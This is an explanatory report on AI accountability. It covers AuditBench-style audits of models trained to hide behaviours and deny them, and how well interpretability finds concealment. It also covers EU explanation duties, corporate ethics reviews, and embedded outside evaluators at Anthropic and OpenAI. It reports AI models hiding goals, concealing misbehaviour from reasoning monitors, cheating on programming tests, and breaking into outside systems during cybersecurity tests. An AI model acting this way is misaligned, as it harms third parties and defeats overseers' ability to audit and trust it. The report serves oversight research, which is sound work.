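Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of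 them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Does it work on the model's internals? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of the conversation | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the tool begins and the model finishes | No | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

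The three best tools all worked from outside the model, using a second model to write a wide variety of prompts. Interpretability tools raised average success on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, although the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With either of two outside tools, it discovered this in 15 of 16 runs. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

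The investigating agent caused part of the problem. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder, from the interpretability company Goodfire, picked out features related to programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A human expert or a more capable agent might have followed the clue. The honesty tool often made models confess to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent followed these false leads.

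Auditors may also need more access than an ordinary customer has. A company that sells a chatbot may not let customers use it to continue raw text or write the user's messages. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in AISI's auditing game, outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

Developers have begun to use interpretability before release. Anthropic included a section on this "white-box" analysis in a system card, apparently the one for Claude Mythos Preview. It also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in its agent tools. *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on that model's card, reports that internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment regularly appeared while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none. Interpretability has the most to offer in such cases, because neither a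 red team nor a monitor that reads the reasoning would have seen the concealment. But Anthropic was examining its own model, and outsiders would need the model's weights to repeat the work.

### What the law asks for

None of this research was designed to satisfy a statute, and the EU AI Act requires something different. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Their instructions must include information on accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, how to explain the output. Article 86, which covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, lets people seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

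A bank could answer much of an Article 86 request without any of the three methods. It could tell the applicant that a model produced a score, that the score fell below the bank's limit, and that an employee reviewed the case. Explaining what produced the score is harder. Attribution suits this best because it gives a short list of familiar factors. But if a second run could produce three different factors, the bank should at least repeat the calculation and tell the applicant only about those that keep appearing. It could also rerun the model with changed figures to show the applicant which changes could improve the score.

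Written reasoning is more dangerous in this role because it is easier to read. A language model that screens job applicants could write a fluent paragraph about experience and skills that never mentions the deciding factor. Interpretability would give applicants a list of internal features, which would mean nothing to most of them. It could be more useful to the provider, who has to understand the system well enough to write honest instructions under Article 13.

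Neither article requires frontier developers to explain how a general-purpose model works. Those that publish interpretability results do so largely by choice, and they decide what to include.

### The case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks companies should avoid much of this difficulty by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining such models after the fact perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm to society. She recommends models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from how the model works.

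The loan example illustrates her point. Income alone adds 0.20 to the score and debt alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each input. An applicant who sees only "income 0.30, debt 0.20" would not learn that the combination mattered. The table of four scores shows this, and a bank with such a small model could publish the table instead.

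*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and questions whether an opaque one is ever necessary when the stakes are high. One of its examples is Google's decision, during the 2018 California wildfires, to replace the official air-quality index with an outside company's secret model. People deciding whether it was safe to go outdoors could not check how the new figure was calculated.

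The argument for simple models is strong for loans, bail and many medical scores, where the data fit in a table and a simple model may be about as accurate as a complex one. It is of little use to someone who needs a program that can write software or hold a conversation, because nobody knows how to make a scorecard do that. A company can still ask whether a particular decision needs such a program. For example, a bank could use a chatbot to talk to applicants and a scorecard to decide on loans, so that applicants can at least understand the decision.

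A simple model does not guarantee that people will notice its mistakes either. In a pilot for their study, Bansal and colleagues used a logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each word in a beer review a weight. The explanation was accurate because it used those weights to choose which influential words to highlight. When the model's advice was wrong, people still did slightly worse with the explanation than without it. They saw only the highlighted words, not the whole formula, but a busy loan officer might see no more than that.

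### What would make an explanation evidence of safety

An explanation that reveals a problem is useful even if the method behind it often fails, because engineers can check the problem. If a feature related to concealment activates while an agent is editing files, someone can look at the files. Explanations are much harder to use as evidence that a model is safe, because that evidence consists of finding no problem, and a method that often fails may have missed one.

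A clean result is stronger evidence when the method finds more of the problems that exist. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit finds 58 per cent of hidden aims, as the best tool in AuditBench does, with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 942 would pass, including 42 with a hidden aim. A clean audit would therefore lower the probability of a hidden aim from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. At a success rate of 22 per cent, the average on AuditBench's hardest models, the probability would fall to about 8 per cent.

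Real audits will also raise false alarms, and AuditBench can't show how many, because every one of its models had a hidden behaviour. A better trial would mix in ordinary models and not tell the auditors how many there were. It would assign tools to auditors at random, with several teams for each combination of weights, training data and outside access, to separate the effect of each. The hidden behaviours would have to include some that arose by accident during normal training, since planted ones may be easier to find. If teams with interpretability tools then caught clearly more of the models with hidden behaviours without wrongly flagging more of the ordinary ones, a regulator could reasonably give weight to a clean result.

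Written reasoning needs a different comparison, between a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions and one that sees only its actions. If the first is no better at catching the same misconduct, access to the reasoning adds nothing. Li and colleagues found something like this in a small test, where a monitor with access to the reasoning correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answers. They want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to state which steps in the argument have evidence behind them and which are assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish some comparisons of monitors with and without the reasoning, but they use different tasks and measures, so nobody can use the results to rank their models.

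A good general test for all three kinds of explanation is whether people who have read one can predict what the model will do in new situations better than people who have not. Some early evidence is favourable. Davies and Bearman say that Mayne and colleagues tested 18 frontier models. The title of the Mayne paper reports that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. A developer could have outsiders run such a test before each release. Repeating it would be necessary because a new model can be much harder to read than the one before it, as GPT-6 Astra was.

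## Can an ethics review change or stop a product?

A government could use a face-recognition system to track down dissidents even if the system worked equally well on every face, resisted every attack and explained each match. Red teamers, security assessors and interpretability researchers would have no fault to report. An ethics reviewer can object to the system's purpose, and some reviewers can refuse a project or make its designers change it.

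Most AI projects fall outside the remit of existing ethics committees. American universities have review boards for research on people, but under federal rules these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research findings. A board therefore protects the volunteers in a study, but not the people later affected by the finished tool. Companies, universities and governments have set up other kinds of review to fill the gap, and the reviewers' power varies widely.

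| Form | Who sits | What triggers a review | What reviewers can decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal office (Microsoft) | Company staff | A use that could affect life chances, safety or human rights | Safeguards before release; sometimes refusal | Senior executives |
| Advisory board (Axon) | Outside specialists | The company asks for advice | Nothing binding | The chief executive |
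| Board committee (OpenAI) | Directors | A major release | Delay or halt | The board that appoints them |
| Funding review (Stanford) | Professors from many departments | A grant application | Approve, ask for changes, or advise against funding | The grant programme |
| Workshop (UK government) | Officials and the project team | The team asks for one | Recommendations | The project team |
| Compulsory committee (China) | Experts in AI, ethics, law and other fields | A project that may pose ethical risks | Approve, require changes, refuse, suspend | State-appointed experts, for listed projects |

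### Microsoft's internal office

Since 2019, Microsoft has reviewed what it calls sensitive uses of AI. A product team has to notify the company's Office of Responsible AI if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Examples include a system that decides who gets health care first and cameras that could deter people from protesting in public. The office then works with the engineers to identify the risks, test for them and add safeguards before release.

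According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the office has handled more than 1,900 cases, nearly a quarter of them (over 450) between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 per cent involved systems built for particular customers. Microsoft's account of the programme doesn't give the number of cases that ended in a refusal or a different design.

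It describes two products that went through the process. One, Copilot Cowork, is an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team were concerned about jailbreaks, hidden instructions in material the agent reads, harmful content and unreliable work. The finished product asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to judge an individual employee's performance.

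Microsoft's Copilot Health answers medical questions. The team identified a risk that people would leave out important details, such as a long flight before their calf began to hurt. The product now asks follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, and Microsoft first released it only to selected American adults.

Review may well have improved both products, but outsiders can't confirm this because Microsoft doesn't describe the designs that the teams first brought to the office. A competent team might have added an approval button without being asked.

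Outright refusals are even harder to trace. Microsoft has said it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A few cases are public because executives or journalists described them. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply face recognition to a California police agency that wanted it for officers' cars and body cameras. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew a feature that was supposed to read people's emotions from their faces.

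Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had turned down a financial firm that wanted help deciding whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about racial and gender bias. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced face-recognition system. These cases are good evidence that internal reviewers sometimes stop a sale or a new feature, but they don't show how often, because companies have little reason to publicise cases where reviewers objected and were overruled.

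A company can also have mixed motives for dropping a project. When Google withdrew in 2018 from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, it said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

An internal ethics office depends on support from senior management. At Microsoft, a council of senior managers from engineering, sales and other divisions, led by Smith and the chief technology officer, oversees the programme. This gives the reviewers access to people who can stop a product, but some of those people also have sales targets. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a Chinese report on AI safety governance, describes a related problem in large companies, where the staff responsible for AI safety often belong to one business department and struggle to coordinate all the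 others.

### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Outside advisers don't depend on the company for their careers, but they usually have no formal power over it. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI, which was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

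The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and was more useful. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough. The board published its reasons, and Axon publicly agreed. This is one of the clearest public cases of an ethics review stopping a product.

Three years later, the board voted eight to four against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. The plans went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Axon paused the project within days, and nine of the 12 members resigned.

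The board's vote did not stop Axon from announcing the drones. They never reached schools, but Axon changed course only after a public outcry that board members contributed to. An advisory board's real power may therefore be its members' freedom to embarrass the company, which works best when the company worries about its reputation.

Even when a company accepts an ethics board's advice, it may later reverse its decision. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which Axon's ethics board had opposed in 2019. The technology had since improved, so a new decision was not necessarily wrong, but by then the board no longer existed in its original form.

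Google's pledge on weapons also shows how a company can change what its reviewers can enforce. After employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. A reviewer could cite that promise to refuse a contract. In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden uses, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. The new principles still include human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. But a reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite a ban and has to argue that the project's harms outweigh its benefits, which is harder.

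### Directors with the power to halt a release

A board committee has more authority than an adviser. In September 2024 OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee, then four directors led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would stay under the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Under the agreement the committee can also halt a release, so the chief executive can't simply ignore it.

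But the committee covers safety and security, which are only part of ethics. It would have a clear reason to stop a model that helps people make weapons, but a much weaker one to stop a reliable product that lets employers watch their staff all day. Directors also depend on managers for information, and they usually become involved late, after the company has spent most of the money. The board committees promised under the White House accord will probably face the same problems.

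Microsoft's board has a committee on environmental, social and public policy that hears regularly from the company's responsible-AI leaders. Microsoft says the committee follows their progress and brings responsible AI into wider discussions of strategy and risk. The role it describes does not include approving each product.

### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, involves reviewers before researchers have made their main choices. The people who designed it evaluated its first year. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Researchers who apply for a grant from a participating programme also submit a statement, usually about a page long for smaller grants, explaining how their project could harm society, particular groups or the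 wider world, and what they will do about it.

The programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund, and at least two professors read each one, including one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective, such as philosophy or history. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and can ask the researchers to respond, several times if necessary. The programme releases no money until the process is complete, but it still makes the final decision.

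In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. The evaluation has some evidence that the panel influenced projects, though a critic could see its support for every proposal as a rubber stamp. On 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned. In a survey, 58 per cent of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design.

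One team planned to develop AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The researchers committed to a design that assumes a teacher is in the room. Another team, working on sensors in buildings, considered making privacy its main research question after the panel reacted strongly.

A third project aimed to detect stress at work. The panel asked how the design would guard against oppressive employers and governments. The researchers promised to protect the data and to explain the privacy features in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, though an employer who wanted to spy on staff could ignore the papers.

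The 58 per cent figure is probably the weakest part of the evaluation. It is based on people's own impressions, from 23 of the 35 small projects, and some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. People from outside the review and the grant programme interviewed 16 researchers, and only four could name a specific change. Six more said it was too early to tell but expected some effect. One said the panel's advice might have changed the project, but the team had already collected its data, even though the review took place at the grant stage.

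The Stanford review has continued to grow. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias was a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent.

One team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel thought the team's first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing a framework for such cases. If no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The institute does not say how often this has happened.

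Companies don't fund their own projects through grant applications, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that they could make ethics review a condition of hiring people for a project. A developer could do the same with computing time, which frontier projects need in large amounts. Reviewers could then raise objections while the project was still easy to change.

### Britain's red-teaming workshops

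The British government has tried an even lighter form of early review, which it calls red teaming. *The Model for Responsible Innovation* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes free workshops for public bodies that are planning or building AI tools. A week before the workshop, the team fills in a sheet about its project. At the workshop, officials lead a discussion of eight subjects: transparency, accountability, human-centred value, fairness, privacy, safety, security and the wellbeing of society. They might ask whether users will know they are dealing with an AI. Afterwards, they write a short report with recommendations, and they hold a follow-up session six months later.

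These workshops are closer to the older military practice of challenging a plan before anyone acts on it than to what AI companies usually mean by red teaming. Participants don't have to attack a model, and there may not be one yet. A team can also conclude that it doesn't need AI at all.

The officials can't make a team follow their recommendations, though some teams have. After workshops on a programme to link data from justice, health and local government, the team adopted a new approach to governance and ethical risk and improved the documentation of its datasets. The energy department's workshop on a chatbot for its project managers raised concerns about sensitive data and bias, which DSIT says the developers could then take into account. DSIT doesn't describe either team abandoning its project.

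### China's compulsory committees

China has gone furthest in making ethics review a legal duty. Its general rules for science and technology date from September 2023, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published a translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Universities, companies and other organisations that do ethically sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a review committee of at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation.

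The industry ministry and other departments opened a draft of more detailed rules for AI to public comment on 7 August 2025. They adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026), and published it in early April. The rules took effect when they were issued, although the word "trial" in their title means that the government expects to revise them.

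Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation of the rules. Before work begins, the project's leader submits a plan covering the algorithms, data sources and likely users, along with an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to consider whether the project benefits people, treats them fairly, stays under control, can be explained, leaves a record of who is responsible and protects privacy. On paper, explainable AI is therefore part of ethics review in China.

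The committee has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or refuse it, and can take longer for a complex case. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee. After approval, the committee reviews the project, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end it if the risks have grown. Few American reviewers have formal power over a project already under way.

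Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that endanger safety or health

In the second review, experts examine whether the committee's first opinion is reasonable and follows the rules, and the committee must base its final decision on the experts' opinion. The committee then checks the project at least every six months. The second category could include almost any popular chatbot, but the rules waive the second review if a project already needs an official filing or approval that includes ethical requirements. Public chatbots have to go through a filing, so many of them may avoid the second review.

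Organisations without a suitable committee can use a service centre, an outside body that local authorities or ministries help to establish. The centres review projects when commissioned, and offer training and advice. A centre can also carry out the second review of a project for the authorities, unless it did the first. In May 2026 the government began a pilot programme in the provinces that host its national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Small companies may find the centres very useful, since they are unlikely to employ an ethicist. The centres could also come to depend on fees from the companies they judge, which is a familiar problem in auditing.

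The committees' legal powers don't make them independent. An ordinary committee belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews, and the project's leader must recognise a possible ethical risk before applying for review. The committees also apply the government's idea of ethics. According to a note accompanying CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, they are to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee might therefore protect workers from an unfair algorithm and also stop a tool that helps citizens to organise.

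It is too early to judge the results. Committees must register with a national platform and submit annual reports, so officials will be able to count refusals and changes. The AI rules do not require them to publish those figures.

### Ethics washing

Critics call principles, boards and reviews "ethics washing" when they make a company look responsible without affecting what it does. The term is a counterpart to "audit-washing".

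Researchers have sometimes treated ethics as a formality. When AI conferences began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, many left the statement out or wrote very little, according to studies cited in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025). Companies' record on ethics review, including Google's council and Axon's drone announcement, is not much more reassuring.

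Defenders of ethics review reply that a count of refusals misses its best work. A reviewer may informally persuade a team to drop a bad idea, and a team that expects a review may never propose the idea at all. One engineer at Stanford said that the prospect of the panel had led colleagues to spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use their technology, because they didn't want to be embarrassed. University review boards rarely reject studies either, and most people don't consider them useless.

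This reply is plausible, but a company with a useless review could give the same one. The number of refusals doesn't show whether a review is effective, and the number of reviews is even less informative. Few refusals could mean either that teams had learned to propose better projects or that reviewers approved everything.

Companies could settle much of the dispute over whether ethics reviews change products by publishing what happened to each case. A table could show how many projects the reviewers approved as submitted, approved with changes or refused, how many the teams withdrew, and how often an executive overruled the reviewers. For a sample of the changed projects, the company could publish the design before and after the review, without customers' names or commercial details, and report a year later whether the change was still in place. Microsoft could begin with its 450 cases,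 and the Chinese authorities could publish national totals from the reports they will already have. The charge of ethics washing would be hard to sustain if reviewers had asked for hundreds of substantial changes and most were still in place, but hard to rebut if nearly every project had passed unchanged or executives had regularly overruled the reviewers on the most profitable ones.

Ideas that teams drop before applying would still be missing from the table. A grant programme could test whether expecting a review changes proposals by telling a random half of its applicants that an ethics panel will read theirs. Independent readers would then compare the first drafts without knowing which applicants had been told. If the applicants who expected a panel had planned better safeguards, that would be evidence for the defenders' view.

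Reviewers also need a way to object publicly when a company overrules them. Outsiders know about the eight-to-four vote at Axon because board members objected in public, which an employee in an internal office can rarely do safely. A company that wanted people to trust its review could promise to publish a short dissent from its reviewers whenever it released a product against their advice.

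## Do outside auditors see enough, stay independent and get heeded?

Outside auditors can in principle object in public, as Axon's ethics board did, and examine evidence that an advisory board never sees. But the developer usually decides which records they can read, which staff they can question and how much of their findings they can publish. Six American developers have promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026, so they are negotiating these terms now.

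### Five kinds of outside service

| Service | Example | Who pays | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial testing | Chatterbox Labs, for Amazon's Nova models | The developer | How often does this model fail a set of tests? |
| Nonprofit evaluation | METR | Mostly donors | What can this model do? |
| Government testing | AISI | Taxpayers | Does this model threaten the public? |
| Certification | Schellman | The company that wants the certificate | Does this company follow a standard's procedures? |
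| Embedded evaluation | Transluce, at OpenAI | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Is the company right about its own risks? |

A commercial testing firm can run the same tests on every new version of a model, which suits a company that releases often. But the client decides what to test, and the testing firm may have other interests. For example, Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, bought the testing firm Chatterbox Labs in December 2025, and IBM makes its own AI models.

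Nonprofit evaluators have more freedom to choose their questions. METR has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on most of its evaluations, but it tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, which was possible because those models are open-weight. With a closed-weight model, an evaluator who has no agreement with the developer sees only what customers see.

Certifiers and government institutes cover other things that auditors miss, but they don't usually examine how a company makes decisions about risk. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company on its equipment, are supposed to do that. They can investigate questions about a model's behaviour by consulting the training records and the people responsible.

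### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems even though one checked far more than the other. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
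| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Very little | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, thoroughly enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | No |

Suppose a company claims it monitors everything its AI agents do on its internal computers. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitoring on a few tasks and accept the company's word that the monitor runs everywhere. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the engineers and read records of past incidents. AAL-3 might require independent confirmation that those records are complete. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to notice if the company had prepared a false set of records or was running agents on computers it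 had not mentioned.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general. To protect secrets at higher levels, they suggest measures such as letting only some of the auditors read the most sensitive documents, on site, or having an AI model summarise files that the auditors are not allowed to see. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change, because an update to a model or its filters can make a report misleading within days. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so people likely to do these audits helped to design the scale.

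### What METR has seen at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4, and those for GPT-5 included deception, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing the final version. A misaligned model could also do its worst damage inside the company, for example by corrupting its successor. Testing a model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of it or how staff respond to an alarm, and much of the risk depends on both.

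Early in 2026, METR began investigating whether AI agents might act against the companies that used them in-house. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning.

METR's next major review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the argument about misalignment that Anthropic had published in August. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

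METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that the risk from its models in July 2026 was low. But of Anthropic's reasons, METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on their training or the company's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

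This agreement offers limited reassurance. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable model may not be, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 when the review came out. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the published one also led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Even an internal report contains only what the company has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*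 (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another incident of similar severity. An outsider relying on the July announcement would have known of only three break-ins. Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth, but they might have missed it if they hadn't had to prepare the records for someone else.

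In October Anthropic offered METR much more access. Six METR employees now have what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. They use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company gave up its veto over what they publish, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

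The first results from a high-access audit appeared on 5 November. METR used a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a large amount of other internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up research at the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

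Readers can't fully judge this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim for a company that has called on the industry to slow down, though it also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

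### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
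| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and from AI-assisted research | Six people, employee-like | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitors | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to redactions |
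| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, test transcripts and safety cases | Released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's own staff, with some public findings |

METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

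The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would give an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly good reason to stay silent.

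Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. The evaluator could look for the gap in the monitor's records and report it. If there were no such records and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it hinders auditors most when records are missing and they most need to rely on staff.

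Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, but the public wouldn't learn from the published version if an internal model cheated far more than the released ones.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. That seems fair, since the November terms clearly improve on a few days of testing before a launch but fall well short of what Altman described.

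Both companies let evaluators disclose when redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement. Such disclosure stops a company from passing off a heavily edited report as complete, but readers still can't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

Researchers could measure the value of deeper access. One team would review a company's risk report without any further access, as METR did in October, while another used full access to study the same models over the same period. Each would record its conclusions before seeing the other's. If they usually agreed, the cheaper review might be enough. If the team with full access kept finding unreported incidents or weaker safeguards, regulators would have a strong reason to insist on full access. Evaluators could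 also check whether a company's records are complete by searching them for incidents already known from the victims.

### Money, friendship and control

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but another remains because an evaluator that offends a developer could lose the access its work depends on.

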